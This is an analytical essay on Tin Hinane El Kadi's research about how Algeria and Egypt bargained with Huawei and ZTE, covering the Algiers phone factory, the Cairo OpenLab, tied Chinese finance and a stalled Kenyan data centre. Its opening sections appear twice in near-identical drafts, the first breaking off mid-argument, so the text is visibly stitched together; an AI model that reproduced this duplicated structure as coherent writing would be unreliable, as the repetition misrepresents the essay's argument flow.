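# Tin Hinane El Kadi on African agency in technology partnerships with China

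## What does El Kadi mean by African agency, and what is her evidence?

Tin Hinane El Kadi is a political economist who studies Chinese technology firms in North Africa, especially the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in Algeria and Egypt. She argues that governments, regulators and firms in the host countries help shape Chinese digital projects once they arrive, and that much Western writing leaves this out. Agency here means the capacity to choose partners and to influence the terms and effects of a deal. She also argues that Algeria and Egypt gained rather little lasting skill or industry from the projects, so her findings only partly support either critics or defenders of the deals.

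El Kadi is Departmental Lecturer in Technology and International Development at Oxford, according to her University of Oxford staff profile, *Tinhinan El Kadi*. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Woven Networks* (2025), at the London School of Economics. In 2015 and 2016 she worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which later gave her wide access for her research. She has also been an associate fellow at the think tank Chatham House and co-founded a social science institute on Algeria, according to her biography in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Tech in North Africa*. AI is a minor topic in her written work, which treats it mostly as one more thing that Chinese firms sell or teach. In May 2025 she spoke on an Oxford panel titled "Will AI Destroy or Save Nature?", listed on the university's events site, OxTalks. No record of her remarks has surfaced, nor has any statement by her on AI from 2026.

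In 2013 China's government launched the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme to finance and build infrastructure abroad. The Digital Silk Road, its digital part, followed in 2015. It consists largely of non-binding memoranda and policy guidelines, and some scholars El Kadi cites see it as more a political slogan than a strategy. She uses the name for any digital project that Chinese firms have built abroad since 2015, such as fibre-optic cables, 4G and 5G networks, and data centres.

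Huawei and ZTE make the hardware for these networks, in competition with Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. A widely repeated estimate puts Huawei's share of Africa's 4G networks at about 70 percent, though El Kadi warns that the share is hard to measure. This is partly because of price. El Kadi (2025), in *Local Visions*, puts the two firms' equipment at 20 to 30 percent below Ericsson's and Nokia's. Another reason is tied finance, in which Chinese state banks lend a government or operator the money for a network on condition that it spends the loan on Chinese contractors. A buyer with no cash can therefore get the equipment, installation and loan in one package.

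### The account she argues against

Many Western analysts treat the Digital Silk Road as a way for China to export its own model of the internet, with close state control over content and data. El Kadi's main example is Jonathan Hillman's 2021 book *The Digital Silk Road*. In her reading, Hillman pictures a single "China Inc." that carries out a master plan for the global internet and transplants an authoritarian model with little local resistance. El Kadi (2025), in *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South*, objects that this makes China all-powerful and everyone else passive, and she blames a shortage of fieldwork in the countries concerned. She also doubts that there is a China Inc., since Chinese firms compete with each other. ZTE entered African markets with prices 30 to 40 percent lower in order to beat Huawei, which had itself come in up to 15 percent below Western bids.

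There are reasons to worry about African dependence on China even without a Chinese master plan, an idea that is fairly easy to refute. *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future*, in The Cairo Review, argues that a continent that can't pay for its own networks comes to depend on whoever will, which for the past decade has mainly been China. Shinn (2024) summarises a similar argument by Stephanie Arnold of the University of Bologna, who thinks that full packages with finance attract African governments more than low prices do, and that they bring Chinese standards and norms along with over-reliance on one supplier. The type of equipment is sometimes a concern too. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

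Together, these points describe how a government can make an active choice when it signs a contract and still become dependent on its supplier. It picks the best offer it has. Ten years later, its hardware, software and engineers' training all come from one firm, and switching would cost too much.

El Kadi accepts much of the pessimists' argument. In her thesis, she argues that cheap infrastructure and training programmes spread Chinese technical standards from the ground up, and that countries without their own industrial policy may end up in a new layer of dependency. But she rejects the idea that this process is centrally directed. Her interviews suggest that profit and local demand drove Huawei and ZTE far more than China's foreign policy did.

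Her best evidence on that question from outside North Africa is a 2019 book by the media scholar Iginio Gagliardone, who compared two democracies, Kenya and Ghana, with two autocracies, Ethiopia and Rwanda. El Kadi reports that Chinese firms worked on both open and closed versions of the internet, depending on the host country's politics, and that the African governments' preferences determined which. This is good evidence that China isn't exporting a single model of the internet, since that should have pushed all four countries in the same direction. It is weaker evidence that the suppliers make no difference, because a government that wants to watch its citizens still needs someone to sell it the tools.

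Resemblance to China therefore needs another explanation, and El Kadi takes one from the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, who in 2021 proposed what they call the "Beijing Effect". They describe three routes by which Chinese ways of governing data spread:

- Governments copy China's rules by choice, because they want control over data and fast digital growth.
- Chinese firms gain weight in the international bodies that set technical standards.
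- Chinese-built infrastructure shapes the conditions under which a country goes digital.

Only the copying is straightforwardly agency. The infrastructure route is close to the pessimists' argument, so the Beijing Effect supports El Kadi's account of motive but does not resolve the worry about dependence.

El Kadi describes Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law as drawing on Chinese practice, and cites reports that the authorities have blocked hundreds of websites. In *Local Visions* she calls the uptake of such models across the Middle East and North Africa "largely demand-driven". That may well be right, but the demand came from rulers, so it shows their agency and not that of the people whose websites were blocked.

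### Three claims in one word

"Agency" can mean that states choose their suppliers, influence the terms of the deals, or capture the benefits. A government might choose Huawei over Ericsson and secure a factory as part of the deal, yet still have no local engineers who can design a router. El Kadi doesn't organize her claims this way, but she argues that African states do have choice and influence, within limits, and largely denies that they have captured the benefits.

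El Kadi's key phrase on choice is "agency of choice". In section 8.2 of the thesis, she concludes that rivalry between China and the West gives political elites a "limited yet meaningful degree" of it. She argues that the United States dominated the internet's standards and platforms for decades but showed little interest in paying for cables and switches in poor countries, and that Chinese firms and banks filled the gap. Western governments then responded with their own offers, including a new US development lender, the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), and a G7 infrastructure partnership in 2022. A government with several potential partners can ask each of them for cheaper loans, easier repayment or more training.

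The agency belongs to elites, and its value depends on the size of the market, local skills and the strength of domestic firms. A country that chooses to build everything to one supplier's standards also has fewer options next time. In the passage, El Kadi argues about what rivalry makes possible, but gives no case of a loan that became cheaper because a rival lender was waiting.

It also depends on the rivalry continuing, which looked doubtful when she was writing because the second Trump administration was cutting foreign aid. News since then suggests that the rivalry is continuing. Schutters (2026), in *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town*, reported in November that the DFC had announced a massive investment in Africa's digital infrastructure.

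El Kadi finds that Huawei adapted the terms of its deals to each government's plans instead of imposing a template. It opened a phone factory in Algiers after Algeria banned phone imports, and the OpenLab, a laboratory for business customers, in Cairo soon after Egypt adopted a new digital strategy. I read these two cases differently, though.

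## What does El Kadi mean by African agency, and what is her evidence?

Tin Hinane El Kadi is a political economist who studies Chinese technology firms in North Africa, mainly the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in Algeria and Egypt. She argues that governments, regulators and firms in the host countries help shape Chinese digital projects once they arrive, and that much Western writing overlooks this. Agency here means the ability to choose partners and to influence the terms and effects of a deal. She also argues that Algeria and Egypt gained rather little lasting skill or industry from the deals, so her work only partly supports either their critics or their defenders.

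El Kadi is Departmental Lecturer in Technology and International Development at Oxford, according to her University of Oxford staff profile, *Tinhinan El Kadi*. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Woven Networks* (2025), at the London School of Economics. In 2015 and 2016, before her doctorate, she worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which later gave her wide access for her research. She has also been an associate fellow at the think tank Chatham House and co-founded a social science institute on Algeria, according to her biography in the Atlantic Council's *Chinese Tech in North Africa*. AI is marginal to her written work, where it appears mostly as one more thing that Chinese firms sell or teach. OxTalks, the university's events site, lists her as a speaker on a May 2025 Oxford panel titled "Will AI Destroy or Save Nature?" No record of her remarks has surfaced, nor has any statement by her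 on AI from 2026.

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of overseas infrastructure finance and construction that China's government launched in 2013. China added the digital part in 2015. It consists largely of non-binding memoranda and policy guidelines, and some scholars El Kadi cites see it as more a political slogan than a strategy. She uses the name for any digital project that Chinese firms have built abroad since 2015, such as fibre-optic cables, 4G and 5G networks, and data centres.

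Huawei and ZTE make the hardware for these networks, in competition with Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. By one much-repeated estimate, Huawei accounts for about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks, though El Kadi warns that the share is hard to measure. Lower prices are part of the reason for Huawei's large share. El Kadi (2025), in *Local Visions*, puts the two Chinese firms' equipment at 20 to 30 percent below the price of rivals like Ericsson and Nokia. Another reason is tied finance, in which Chinese state banks lend a government or operator the money for a network on condition that it spends the loan on Chinese contractors. A buyer with no cash can therefore get the equipment, the installation and the loan in one package.

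### The account she argues against

In *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South*, El Kadi (2025) objects that many Western analysts' accounts of the Digital Silk Road make China all-powerful and everyone else passive, and she blames a shortage of fieldwork in the countries concerned. These analysts treat the Digital Silk Road as a way for China to export its own model of the internet, with close state control over content and data. Her main example is Jonathan Hillman's 2021 book *The Digital Silk Road*. In her reading, Hillman describes a single "China Inc." that carries out a master plan for the global internet and transplants an authoritarian model without much local resistance. She also doubts that there is a China Inc. Chinese firms have undercut each other in ways that would be unlikely under a single plan. When ZTE entered African markets, it cut prices by 30 to 40 percent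 to beat Huawei, which had itself come in up to 15 percent below Western bids.

There is reason to worry about China's role even without a master plan, an idea that is fairly easy to refute. *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future*, in The Cairo Review, argues that a continent that can't pay for its own networks comes to depend on whoever will, which for the past decade has mainly been China. Shinn (2024) summarises a similar argument by Stephanie Arnold of the University of Bologna, who thinks that Chinese contractors win more because they offer full packages with finance than because their prices are low, and that Chinese standards and norms come with the package. Some of the equipment is also worrying. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations.

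Taken together, these points suggest that a government can actively choose the best offer it has when it signs a deal and still become dependent on the supplier. Ten years later, its hardware, software and engineers' training may all come from one firm, and switching would be too expensive.

El Kadi accepts much of this. In the thesis she argues that cheap infrastructure and training programmes spread Chinese technical standards from the ground up, and that countries without an active industrial policy may end up in a new layer of dependency. But she rejects the idea of central direction. Her interviews suggest that profit and local demand drove Huawei and ZTE far more than China's foreign policy did. She therefore disagrees with the pessimists mostly about who starts the process, and much less about where it could lead.

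Her best evidence from outside North Africa on whether China exports a single model of the internet is a 2019 book by the media scholar Iginio Gagliardone, who compared two democracies, Kenya and Ghana, with two autocracies, Ethiopia and Rwanda. According to El Kadi, he found that Chinese firms worked on both open and closed versions of the internet, depending on the host country's politics, and that the African governments' preferences determined the direction. This is good evidence against a uniform export, which should have pushed all four countries the same way. It is weaker evidence that suppliers make no difference, since a government that wants to watch its citizens still needs someone to sell it the tools.

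Where African rules do resemble China's, then, something else has to explain it. El Kadi turns to the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, who in 2021 proposed what they call the "Beijing Effect". They describe three routes by which Chinese ways of governing data spread:

- Governments copy China's rules by choice, because they want control over data and fast digital growth.
- Chinese firms gain weight in the international bodies that set technical standards.
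- Chinese-built infrastructure shapes the conditions under which a country goes digital.

Only the copying is agency in a straightforward sense. The infrastructure route is close to the pessimists' argument. The Beijing Effect therefore supports El Kadi on motive but does not resolve the worry about dependence.

El Kadi describes Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law as drawing on Chinese practice, and cites reports that the authorities have restricted access to hundreds of websites. In *Local Visions* she calls the uptake of authoritarian-leaning models in the Middle East and North Africa "largely demand-driven". That may well be right, but the demand came from rulers, so the agency was theirs and not that of the people who lost access to those websites.

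### Three claims in one word

"Agency" can mean that states choose their suppliers, influence the terms of the deals, or capture the benefits. A state can have some of these without the others. For example, a government might choose Huawei over Ericsson and get a factory out of the deal, but still have nobody at home who could design a router. El Kadi doesn't set out her claims this way, but the distinction makes her position easier to follow. She argues that African states have choice and influence, within limits, but largely denies that they have captured the benefits.

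In section 8.2 of the thesis, El Kadi argues that rivalry between China and Western governments gives political elites a "limited yet meaningful degree" of what she calls "agency of choice". By her account, the United States dominated the internet's standards and platforms for decades but was reluctant to pay for cables and switches in poor countries. Chinese firms and banks filled the gap. Western governments then responded with their own offers, including a new US development lender, the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), and a G7 infrastructure partnership in 2022. A government with several competing offers can ask each bidder for cheaper loans, easier repayment or more training.

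This agency belongs to elites, and its value depends on the size of the market, local skills and the strength of domestic firms. A country's choices can also narrow its later options if it builds everything to one supplier's standards. El Kadi's argument in the passage is about what rivalry makes possible, and it includes no case of a loan that became cheaper because a rival lender was waiting.

It also matters that the rivalry continues. This looked uncertain when she finished the thesis, because the second Trump administration was proposing cuts to foreign aid. Later news supports her on this point, as Schutters (2026), in *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town*, reported in November that the DFC had announced a massive investment in Africa's digital infrastructure.

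El Kadi finds that Huawei adapted the terms of its deals to each government's plans instead of imposing a template. It opened a phone factory in Algiers after Algeria banned phone imports, and the OpenLab, a laboratory for business customers, in Cairo soon after Egypt adopted a new digital strategy. The factory is stronger evidence of government influence because it comes much closer to being a concession that Huawei would rather not have made. With the OpenLab, Huawei may just have been good at tailoring its pitch to a national strategy.

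El Kadi is mostly negative about the benefits, with the clear exception of internet access. Using data on 132 countries from 2008 to 2022, she estimates that joining the Belt and Road Initiative raised the share of people with internet access by 2.82 percentage points, or about 1.4 million people in a country of 50 million. Membership is only a stand-in for Chinese involvement, and the estimate doesn't measure whether any government bargained well. She calls the Chinese firms' role in technological upgrading, the move by local firms and workers into more complex and productive activities, "at best mixed", and finds that their Western competitors guarded their knowledge too. She adds that both governments appeared to put quick access to modern networks ahead of long-term learning, which would make the poor result partly their own choice.

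Keeping the three claims separate is useful because companies selling the technology also talk about African agency. At a trade fair in Cape Town in November 2026, an executive of the Chinese supplier CICT said that Africa should remain the driving force behind its own digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms eye partnership in Africa's digital future* (2026). NewsDay's *Digital Silk Road*, an opinion piece from Zimbabwe defending the programme, describes African nations as "not passive recipients". El Kadi would agree with both remarks, but neither is evidence of who ended up with the skills.

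### The fieldwork

El Kadi's evidence on bargaining and training comes mostly from semi-structured interviews, in which she asked a list of open questions and followed up on the answers. She had done 71 interviews by March 2022 and, according to the *Unpacking* article, 107 by July 2024. In her thesis she also reports 107, but she gives October 2024 as the end of fieldwork and breaks the interviews down differently.

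| Group | Article | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Local subcontractors, suppliers and customers of Huawei and ZTE | 18 | 17 |
| Current and former Huawei and ZTE engineers and managers | 25 | 28 |
| ICT experts and researchers | 21 | 18 |
| Students and instructors on Huawei and ZTE training programmes | 16 | 19 |
| Engineers and managers at Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco | 14 | 17 |
| Policymakers | 13 | 8 |
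| Total | 107 | 107 |

El Kadi doesn't explain the difference. Six of the interviews she lists in the thesis took place after July 2024, so she seems to have dropped or re-sorted some people. The difference matters most for the policymakers, who number either 13 or eight, because they might have seen a negotiation from the inside. The eight include an Algerian minister responsible for the knowledge economy and start-ups, an adviser to that ministry and one of its officials. The other five are Egyptian, and three of them had already left office. The list doesn't show that any of the eight had negotiated with Huawei.

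Documents don't fill the gap, because El Kadi writes that the contracts are hard to access, and Huawei's local subsidiaries don't have to publish their accounts. For example, she describes "fierce negotiations" between Huawei and the government over the Algiers factory, but the interviews she cites on the factory are with a former assembly line manager and an ICT expert. They are better placed to describe what the plant did than what each side demanded and gave up. Her evidence on training is much stronger, because she can draw on students, instructors, engineers and subcontractors and check what they say against one another.

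Her old job gave her access to firms that rarely talk to outsiders, but finding people through former colleagues and their contacts can skew the sample. She acknowledges this risk and tried to reduce it by approaching engineers on LinkedIn. Some interviewees suspected her of working for a rival company or an intelligence service, and some company representatives gave only the public relations line. In Egypt she could not record interviews and relied on written notes. The design's best feature is her interviews with staff at Western competitors, which let her distinguish what is peculiar to Huawei from what every equipment maker does.

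### Two states and a continent

El Kadi usually writes about "local agency" or the agency of host countries, and her own evidence comes from Algeria and Egypt. She chose them because they are major markets for Chinese firms and because she had contacts there. They are not typical. Both are middle-income countries with a supply of trained engineers and local electronics makers. Egypt can offer a market of over 100 million people. Algeria has oil and gas revenue, is not a member of the World Trade Organization, and has long used import bans and local-content rules.

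A smaller and poorer state would probably have less to bargain with, so El Kadi's positive findings about influence are less likely to apply there. Her negative finding is more likely to apply, because if these two countries struggled to turn Chinese projects into skills and industry, a country with fewer engineers is unlikely to find it easier. She cites research from further south that gives some support to the idea that bargaining power matters. Carlos Oya and Florian Schaefer found that locals made up around 90 percent of the workforce in Chinese firms in Ethiopia and 74 percent in Angola, and they attributed the gap largely to what each state was able to demand. But they studied construction and manufacturing, where jobs are easier to localise than in network design.

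The debate continues. *China and African Sovereignty* (2026), which QOSHE reposted from *The Diplomat*, is an April article by Zenel Garcia and Alex Marino, who teach at the US Army War College. They acknowledge that the Chinese presence is large. Huawei has more than 70 cloud and e-government deals across 41 countries, and sub-Saharan Africa has the largest regional share, at 36 percent. But they deny that contracts amount to control. They point out that Kenya's rules on storing data inside the country bind American and Chinese firms alike, and that the Kenyan government modelled its framework largely on European law. A month later, *The Diplomat* published *What Critics Get Wrong About China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), about the programme's appeal to recipient governments.

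Garcia and Marino think agency is strongest where regulators function, and they name Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Rwanda, but not Algeria or Egypt, the countries El Kadi studies. Their evidence also differs from hers because it is mainly laws and strategies, and a law on where data must be stored doesn't determine who runs the servers. El Kadi looked at two organisations that had to decide this, Algeria's state energy company Sonatrach and Egypt's National Research Centre. Both set out to keep their data in the country in their own data centres, then handed the management to Huawei.

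## How have Algeria and Egypt bargained with Huawei, and what limits their leverage?

Of the bargains in El Kadi's work, Algeria's phone factory comes closest to one that an outsider can follow from beginning to end. Huawei wanted access to about 44 million consumers, and the government made that access depend on local production. Egypt published a national digital strategy and got a laboratory. Both states have also tried to benefit from the rivalry between China and the West, but this works only when the West makes a worthwhile offer, which it mostly hasn't.

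### The Algiers phone factory

Oil and gas bring in 86 percent of Algeria's export revenue, according to World Bank figures that El Kadi cites. After prices crashed in 2014, the government wanted to save foreign currency, so it cut imports and tried to replace them with local production. In 2018 it banned the import of about 900 products, including mobile phones, so foreign phone makers had to assemble phones in Algeria to keep selling them there.

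El Kadi (2022) writes in *How Huawei’s Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* that the Algerian government had been negotiating with several phone makers, and that Samsung announced an assembly plant with a local distributor, Timecom, in December 2017. The phone ban came a month later, according to ITWeb Africa's *Huawei looks to increase North Africa market share*, so Samsung either expected the ban or had already agreed to build. Huawei followed in January 2019 with a plant in Oued Smar, an industrial area on the eastern outskirts of Algiers, in a joint venture with the Algerian firm AFGO-Tech. El Kadi thinks Huawei agreed because it feared losing customers to Samsung.

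The plant started with a single model, the Y7 Prime, and Chinese specialists supervised the Algerian staff for the first few months. It eventually employed about 140 Algerians, including twelve engineers who had trained in Shenzhen. It could make 15,000 phones a month at first and 30,000 later. That later capacity, 360,000 phones a year, was less than a quarter of the 1.5 million that Samsung's plant could make.

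Huawei lost little by making this concession. Its share of the Algerian phone market rose from about 6 percent in December 2018 to a peak of 12.3 percent in August 2020, and it overtook Condor, the main Algerian brand. The factory probably doesn't explain all of this growth, since the ban also hurt any rival that didn't assemble phones locally.

Algeria gained less. The factory assembled kits that Huawei made in China, some partly put together and others shipped as loose parts. A line manager told El Kadi that every component came from China, as did the boxes and the tape that sealed them. Huawei had planned to raise local content to 40 percent by buying batteries and chargers in Algeria, but a manager in its device business told her that the company had struggled to find suitable suppliers.

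The kits also defeated the purpose of the ban, because Algeria was still spending foreign currency on nearly everything inside the phone. Officials called the practice "fictitious production" and "disguised import". Their complaint covered the whole industry, since assemblers from other countries did the same. The government then banned the kits too. Huawei's plant stopped work in January 2021 and laid off its workers indefinitely. El Kadi told an Atlantic Council podcast in 2022 that other companies' plants had also shut.

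The original ban covered finished phones but not kits, so Huawei could comply by moving only assembly, the last and simplest step of production, to Algiers. Closing this loophole didn't lead Huawei to buy Algerian parts, because there were hardly any suitable ones. Huawei was willing to set up an assembly line to gain access to the market, but apparently not to pay for building up a local supply chain.

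### Has the plant reopened?

Huawei's assembly lines in Algeria seem not to have restarted. They were still idle when El Kadi wrote her *Unpacking* article, which the journal accepted in September 2025, and no later report of a restart has surfaced. Huawei still has relations with the government. In April 2026 the minister for start-ups met the new head of Huawei's Algerian subsidiary to discuss start-ups and the use of AI, according to AL24 News' *Algeria Explores Stronger Digital Economy Cooperation with Huawei* (2026).

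Other Chinese companies have brought phone assembly back to Algeria. At a meeting in Algiers in April 2024, phone makers told three ministers that their production lines were ready to restart, The Maghreb Times reported. In August 2025 the Algerian firm Sacomi announced that it would make phones with ZTE's Nubia brand. Algeria Invest's *Smartphones Made in Algeria* (2025) put local content at 30 percent, with a target above 45 percent. A year later the Chinese phone maker Vivo opened a plant in Oran with an Algerian partner. Developing Telecoms' *Vivo opens smartphone assembly plant in Algeria as it targets local production* put its initial capacity at 2,000 phones a day, and Idir's *Smartphones : la marque chinoise Vivo inaugure son usine en Algérie* (2026) put its maximum at 6,000.

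| Plant | Stated capacity | Phones a year | Direct jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, announced 2017 | 1.5 million a year | 1.5 million | 400 (estimate) |
| Huawei, at opening in 2019 | 15,000 a month | 180,000 | about 40 |
| Huawei, after expansion | 30,000 a month | 360,000 | about 140 |
| Vivo, at opening in 2026 | 2,000 a day | about 600,000 | nearly 200 |
| Vivo, planned | 6,000 a day | about 1.8 million | 600 (target) |

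The annual figures for Vivo are based on 300 working days. On that basis, Vivo's starting capacity is well above Huawei's peak, which suggests that the Algerian market still gives the government bargaining power. Sacomi's 45 percent is a target, and Huawei also had a target, so it's too early to say whether the government is getting more in return this time.

### The Cairo OpenLab

Egypt had less need than Algeria to use threats. Huawei had run its North African headquarters from Cairo since 1999 and opened a training centre there in 2005, with an initial investment of $20 million. Under its ICT 2030 strategy, the government then set out to expand networks, train people and make Egypt a regional centre for innovation. Egypt also passed an investment law in 2017 that made it easier for foreign firms to enter and rewarded those that moved activities into the country.

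A few months after the government adopted the strategy, Huawei announced an OpenLab in Cairo's Smart Village business park, a 400-square-metre facility where it and local partners would develop applications for business and government customers. It was one of eight OpenLabs in the world at the time and the second in Africa, after Johannesburg. El Kadi sees the choice of Cairo as a response to Egypt's aims to produce more of its own software applications and export more digital services.

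The lab works on applications for public safety, city management, digital government and education. Huawei calls this "non-technological" research and development. El Kadi found no plans to work on AI-driven applications, sensors or the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices). Huawei keeps its advanced research in China and in countries with strict intellectual property laws, such as France, where it opened a research centre in 2020. El Kadi told the Atlantic Council that, judging by her interviews in Egypt, the lab doesn't seem to do any significant research and development.

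Huawei seems to have opened the OpenLab more to win business than because the Egyptian state bargained for it. In Algeria, Huawei changed its behaviour twice, each time after the rules changed, but there was no similar shift in Egypt. Huawei already had four other centres in Cairo and had just opened a similar lab in Johannesburg, so it might well have opened this one without ICT 2030. At the launch, Ni Zheng, its regional head for business customers, gave largely commercial reasons, including the maturity of Cairo's market and its influence on neighbouring countries.

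El Kadi could reply that a big customer doesn't need to make threats. If Huawei reads a government's strategy and shapes its investments to fit, the government has influenced Huawei even without negotiating. I think that is right, but this kind of influence only gets a country what the company was happy to give. Egypt wanted to be a hub for innovation, and Huawei supported the kind of innovation that helps sell Huawei equipment.

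### Refusing to pick sides

Diplomats in Algeria and Egypt told El Kadi that the best strategy for a middle-income country was not to pick sides, which matches her argument about rivalry between the powers. In the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Collective bargaining would help maximise gains from negotiations with leading tech firms*, an interview for a project at Oxford, she reports that they would work with whichever firm had the best offer on technology and cost, and use the different powers to pursue their own economic, political and security goals.

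Through its Clean Network programme, the first Trump administration urged countries to remove Chinese equipment from their networks. El Kadi says Washington offered developing countries loans to replace it with American equipment that cost more and was supposedly more secure. The Egyptian policymakers she spoke to found this "very insulting", given how much infrastructure Egypt still needed.

A loan to replace equipment that already works leaves a country with more debt and no more people online. El Kadi writes that such schemes risk looking "tone-deaf" in places still trying to fill large gaps in their networks. The security argument wasn't very persuasive either. She told the Atlantic Council that Chinese spying is a real risk, but that for a country with foreign equipment the question is often "who is going to spy on you", not whether someone will.

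Egypt and Algeria kept buying from Huawei, so they could clearly say no to Washington, but it's less clear that they could have turned Huawei down. In the same interview where she reports the diplomats' strategy, El Kadi says that Chinese prices and loans often leave countries like Algeria and Egypt with no alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with that strategy. A buyer who talks to everyone but can afford only one seller keeps its diplomatic freedom but gains little commercial leverage, especially since Huawei presumably knows what its rivals charge.

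Existing networks add to Huawei's advantage. El Kadi expects it to supply much of Africa's 5G for that reason.

### The price and the loan

Huawei's price advantage varies with the type of equipment, and El Kadi gave a wider range, 10 to 30 percent, on the Atlantic Council podcast. A discount of that size would win many contracts on its own, but Huawei can also offer tied finance.

The industry calls the package "EPC + F", for engineering, procurement and construction plus finance. The lenders are usually two state policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, though commercial banks sometimes take part. The banks don't ask for political reforms in return. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University counted more than 70 loan-backed projects in Africa between 2000 and 2019 that involved Huawei.

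In 2018, for example, the state-owned operator Telecom Egypt needed to build its 4G network, including the core, which directs calls and data, and the transport links that carry traffic between sites. Huawei brokered a $200 million loan that involved the Bank of China and China's state export credit insurer. Such insurers typically cover lenders if a foreign borrower doesn't pay. The loan let Telecom Egypt get its network straight away and pay for it over time from customer income.

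Ahmed El Beheiry, then Telecom Egypt's chief executive, said that the company had looked for long-term finance at the lowest possible cost, with payments that matched its cash flow. He also said that the loan package made purchasing simpler and let Huawei expand its business in Egypt. His account suggests that Telecom Egypt had compared terms, which is some evidence of agency, but he had just signed the loan and was unlikely to criticize it.

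If the whole $200 million went on equipment and Huawei was 10 to 30 percent cheaper than its Western rivals, the same equipment from one of them would have cost about $222 million to $286 million, and Telecom Egypt would also have needed another lender. To beat Huawei, a rival had to match both the price and the credit. An employee of the French-American equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent once said that if his company went under, the cause would be the China Development Bank, not Huawei.

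Tying the loan to the equipment also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. Telecom Egypt couldn't use the Chinese loan to seek a better network from Ericsson. It is also hard for the buyer to judge the deal, because a low interest rate can offset a high equipment price, or the other way round. El Kadi doesn't give the loan's interest rate, so it's impossible to say how well Telecom Egypt did.

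This limit applies more to Egypt, which is short of cash, than to Algeria, which pays for much of its infrastructure with public funds. Algeria should therefore find it easier to make suppliers compete, although it doesn't always try. In 2024 its president ordered officials to give Huawei a large data centre contract without an open tender.

Western governments can't easily copy the Chinese package. El Kadi notes that international agreements, including those of the OECD's donor committee, limit how far traditional lenders can tie loans to contracts for companies from their own countries, and that Ericsson and Nokia can't afford to lend the money themselves. The rules on tied aid are meant to protect borrowers, but in this case they leave them with fewer offers.

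### A test in Kenya

A project in Kenya has tested whether a Western company could do better. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced a $1 billion data centre that would run on geothermal power at Olkaria. It would also host a new East African region for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). The first phase would use about 100 megawatts and open in 2026, with a long-term goal of 1 gigawatt. The project was also meant as a counterweight to Chinese technology companies in Africa, as Quartz (2026) reported, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its own systems as part of its partnership with Microsoft.

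The companies asked the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and talks on the project broke down when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). President William Ruto also said that Kenya would have to "switch off half the country" to power the data centre. Officials insisted in May that the project was still alive. But in August Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended, and in September Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

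Akwagyiram (2026), in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*, sees the case as a sign of how hard it is to compete with Chinese state credit. Western developers pay more to borrow because lenders see Africa as risky, and these developers need a way to make a profit in markets where customers have little to spend. He writes that Chinese policy banks move risk from African treasuries to Chinese lenders.

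That seems only half right, because Telecom Egypt still has to repay its loan even if too few people sign up for 4G. The Chinese lender and insurer bear the risk of default, but Telecom Egypt bears the risk that the network won't pay for itself. Microsoft's proposal would have left Kenya with a similar risk, since the government would have paid for computing capacity whether or not it needed it. An important difference is that Telecom Egypt was paying for its own network, while Kenya would have been paying for space in someone else's data centre.

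Kenya is also an imperfect test because a data centre of this size needs far more power than a phone network. A Chinese company would have faced the same electricity shortage, which cheap credit for servers wouldn't have fixed. So the case is better evidence that Western offers can be hard for African governments to accept than that a Chinese offer would have succeeded.

Still, the Kenyan government didn't give Microsoft the guarantee the company wanted, even with a flagship project at stake. Whether that was good bargaining depends on what Kenya gets instead. When the talks stalled, a 60-megawatt data centre with a local developer, EcoCloud, remained under discussion.

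## Did the deals build local skills and industry?

According to El Kadi, the Chinese projects widened internet access in Algeria and Egypt but brought few other lasting gains. Local engineers and firms learned to install and run the equipment, but mostly not to design it, make it or compete with the companies that sold it.

### More people online

El Kadi bases her estimate of a 2.82-point rise in internet access on 104 members of the Belt and Road Initiative and 28 economies outside it. Her method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in access after a country joined with the change over the same years in countries that didn't. This removes the effects of fixed differences between countries, such as geography, and of worldwide trends, such as cheaper phones. She also allows a year for membership to take effect.

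The two groups are very different, though. Average income per person was about $19,900 among members and $33,400 among non-members. El Kadi therefore estimates each country's probability of joining, p, from its income, urban population, foreign investment, internet costs and education spending. She then gives each non-member a weight of p/(1 − p). A non-member with an 80 percent chance of joining gets a weight of 4, and one with a 20 percent chance gets 0.25, so the non-members most like the members count most.

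The result holds up fairly well. Access in the two groups moved in parallel before the members joined, and a clear gap opened from the second year after they did. Other versions of the model give estimates from about 2.4 to 3.1 points. But with only 28 non-members, a few of the poorer ones probably strongly influence the estimate.

A bigger problem is that El Kadi uses Belt and Road membership to stand in for Chinese involvement, because data on telecoms contracts are incomplete. She points out that Belt and Road countries received 82 percent of China's overseas development finance between 2000 and 2021. But Huawei had set up in Algeria and Egypt by 1999, so the date a country joined doesn't show when Chinese equipment arrived. The estimate probably also includes other effects of closer ties with China, such as new power lines and more trade.

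In 2020 Algeria's state operator, Algérie Télécom, hired Huawei and ZTE to bring fibre-optic broadband to homes. The number of connected households rose from 53,000 in November 2020 to 1.5 million three years later. Another supplier might have managed this, but probably at a higher price.

### Where trained staff go

Knowledge can spread from a foreign firm when its staff change employers and when it works with suppliers, customers and universities. El Kadi calls these ties linkages, and she examines both whether they exist and what people learn through them.

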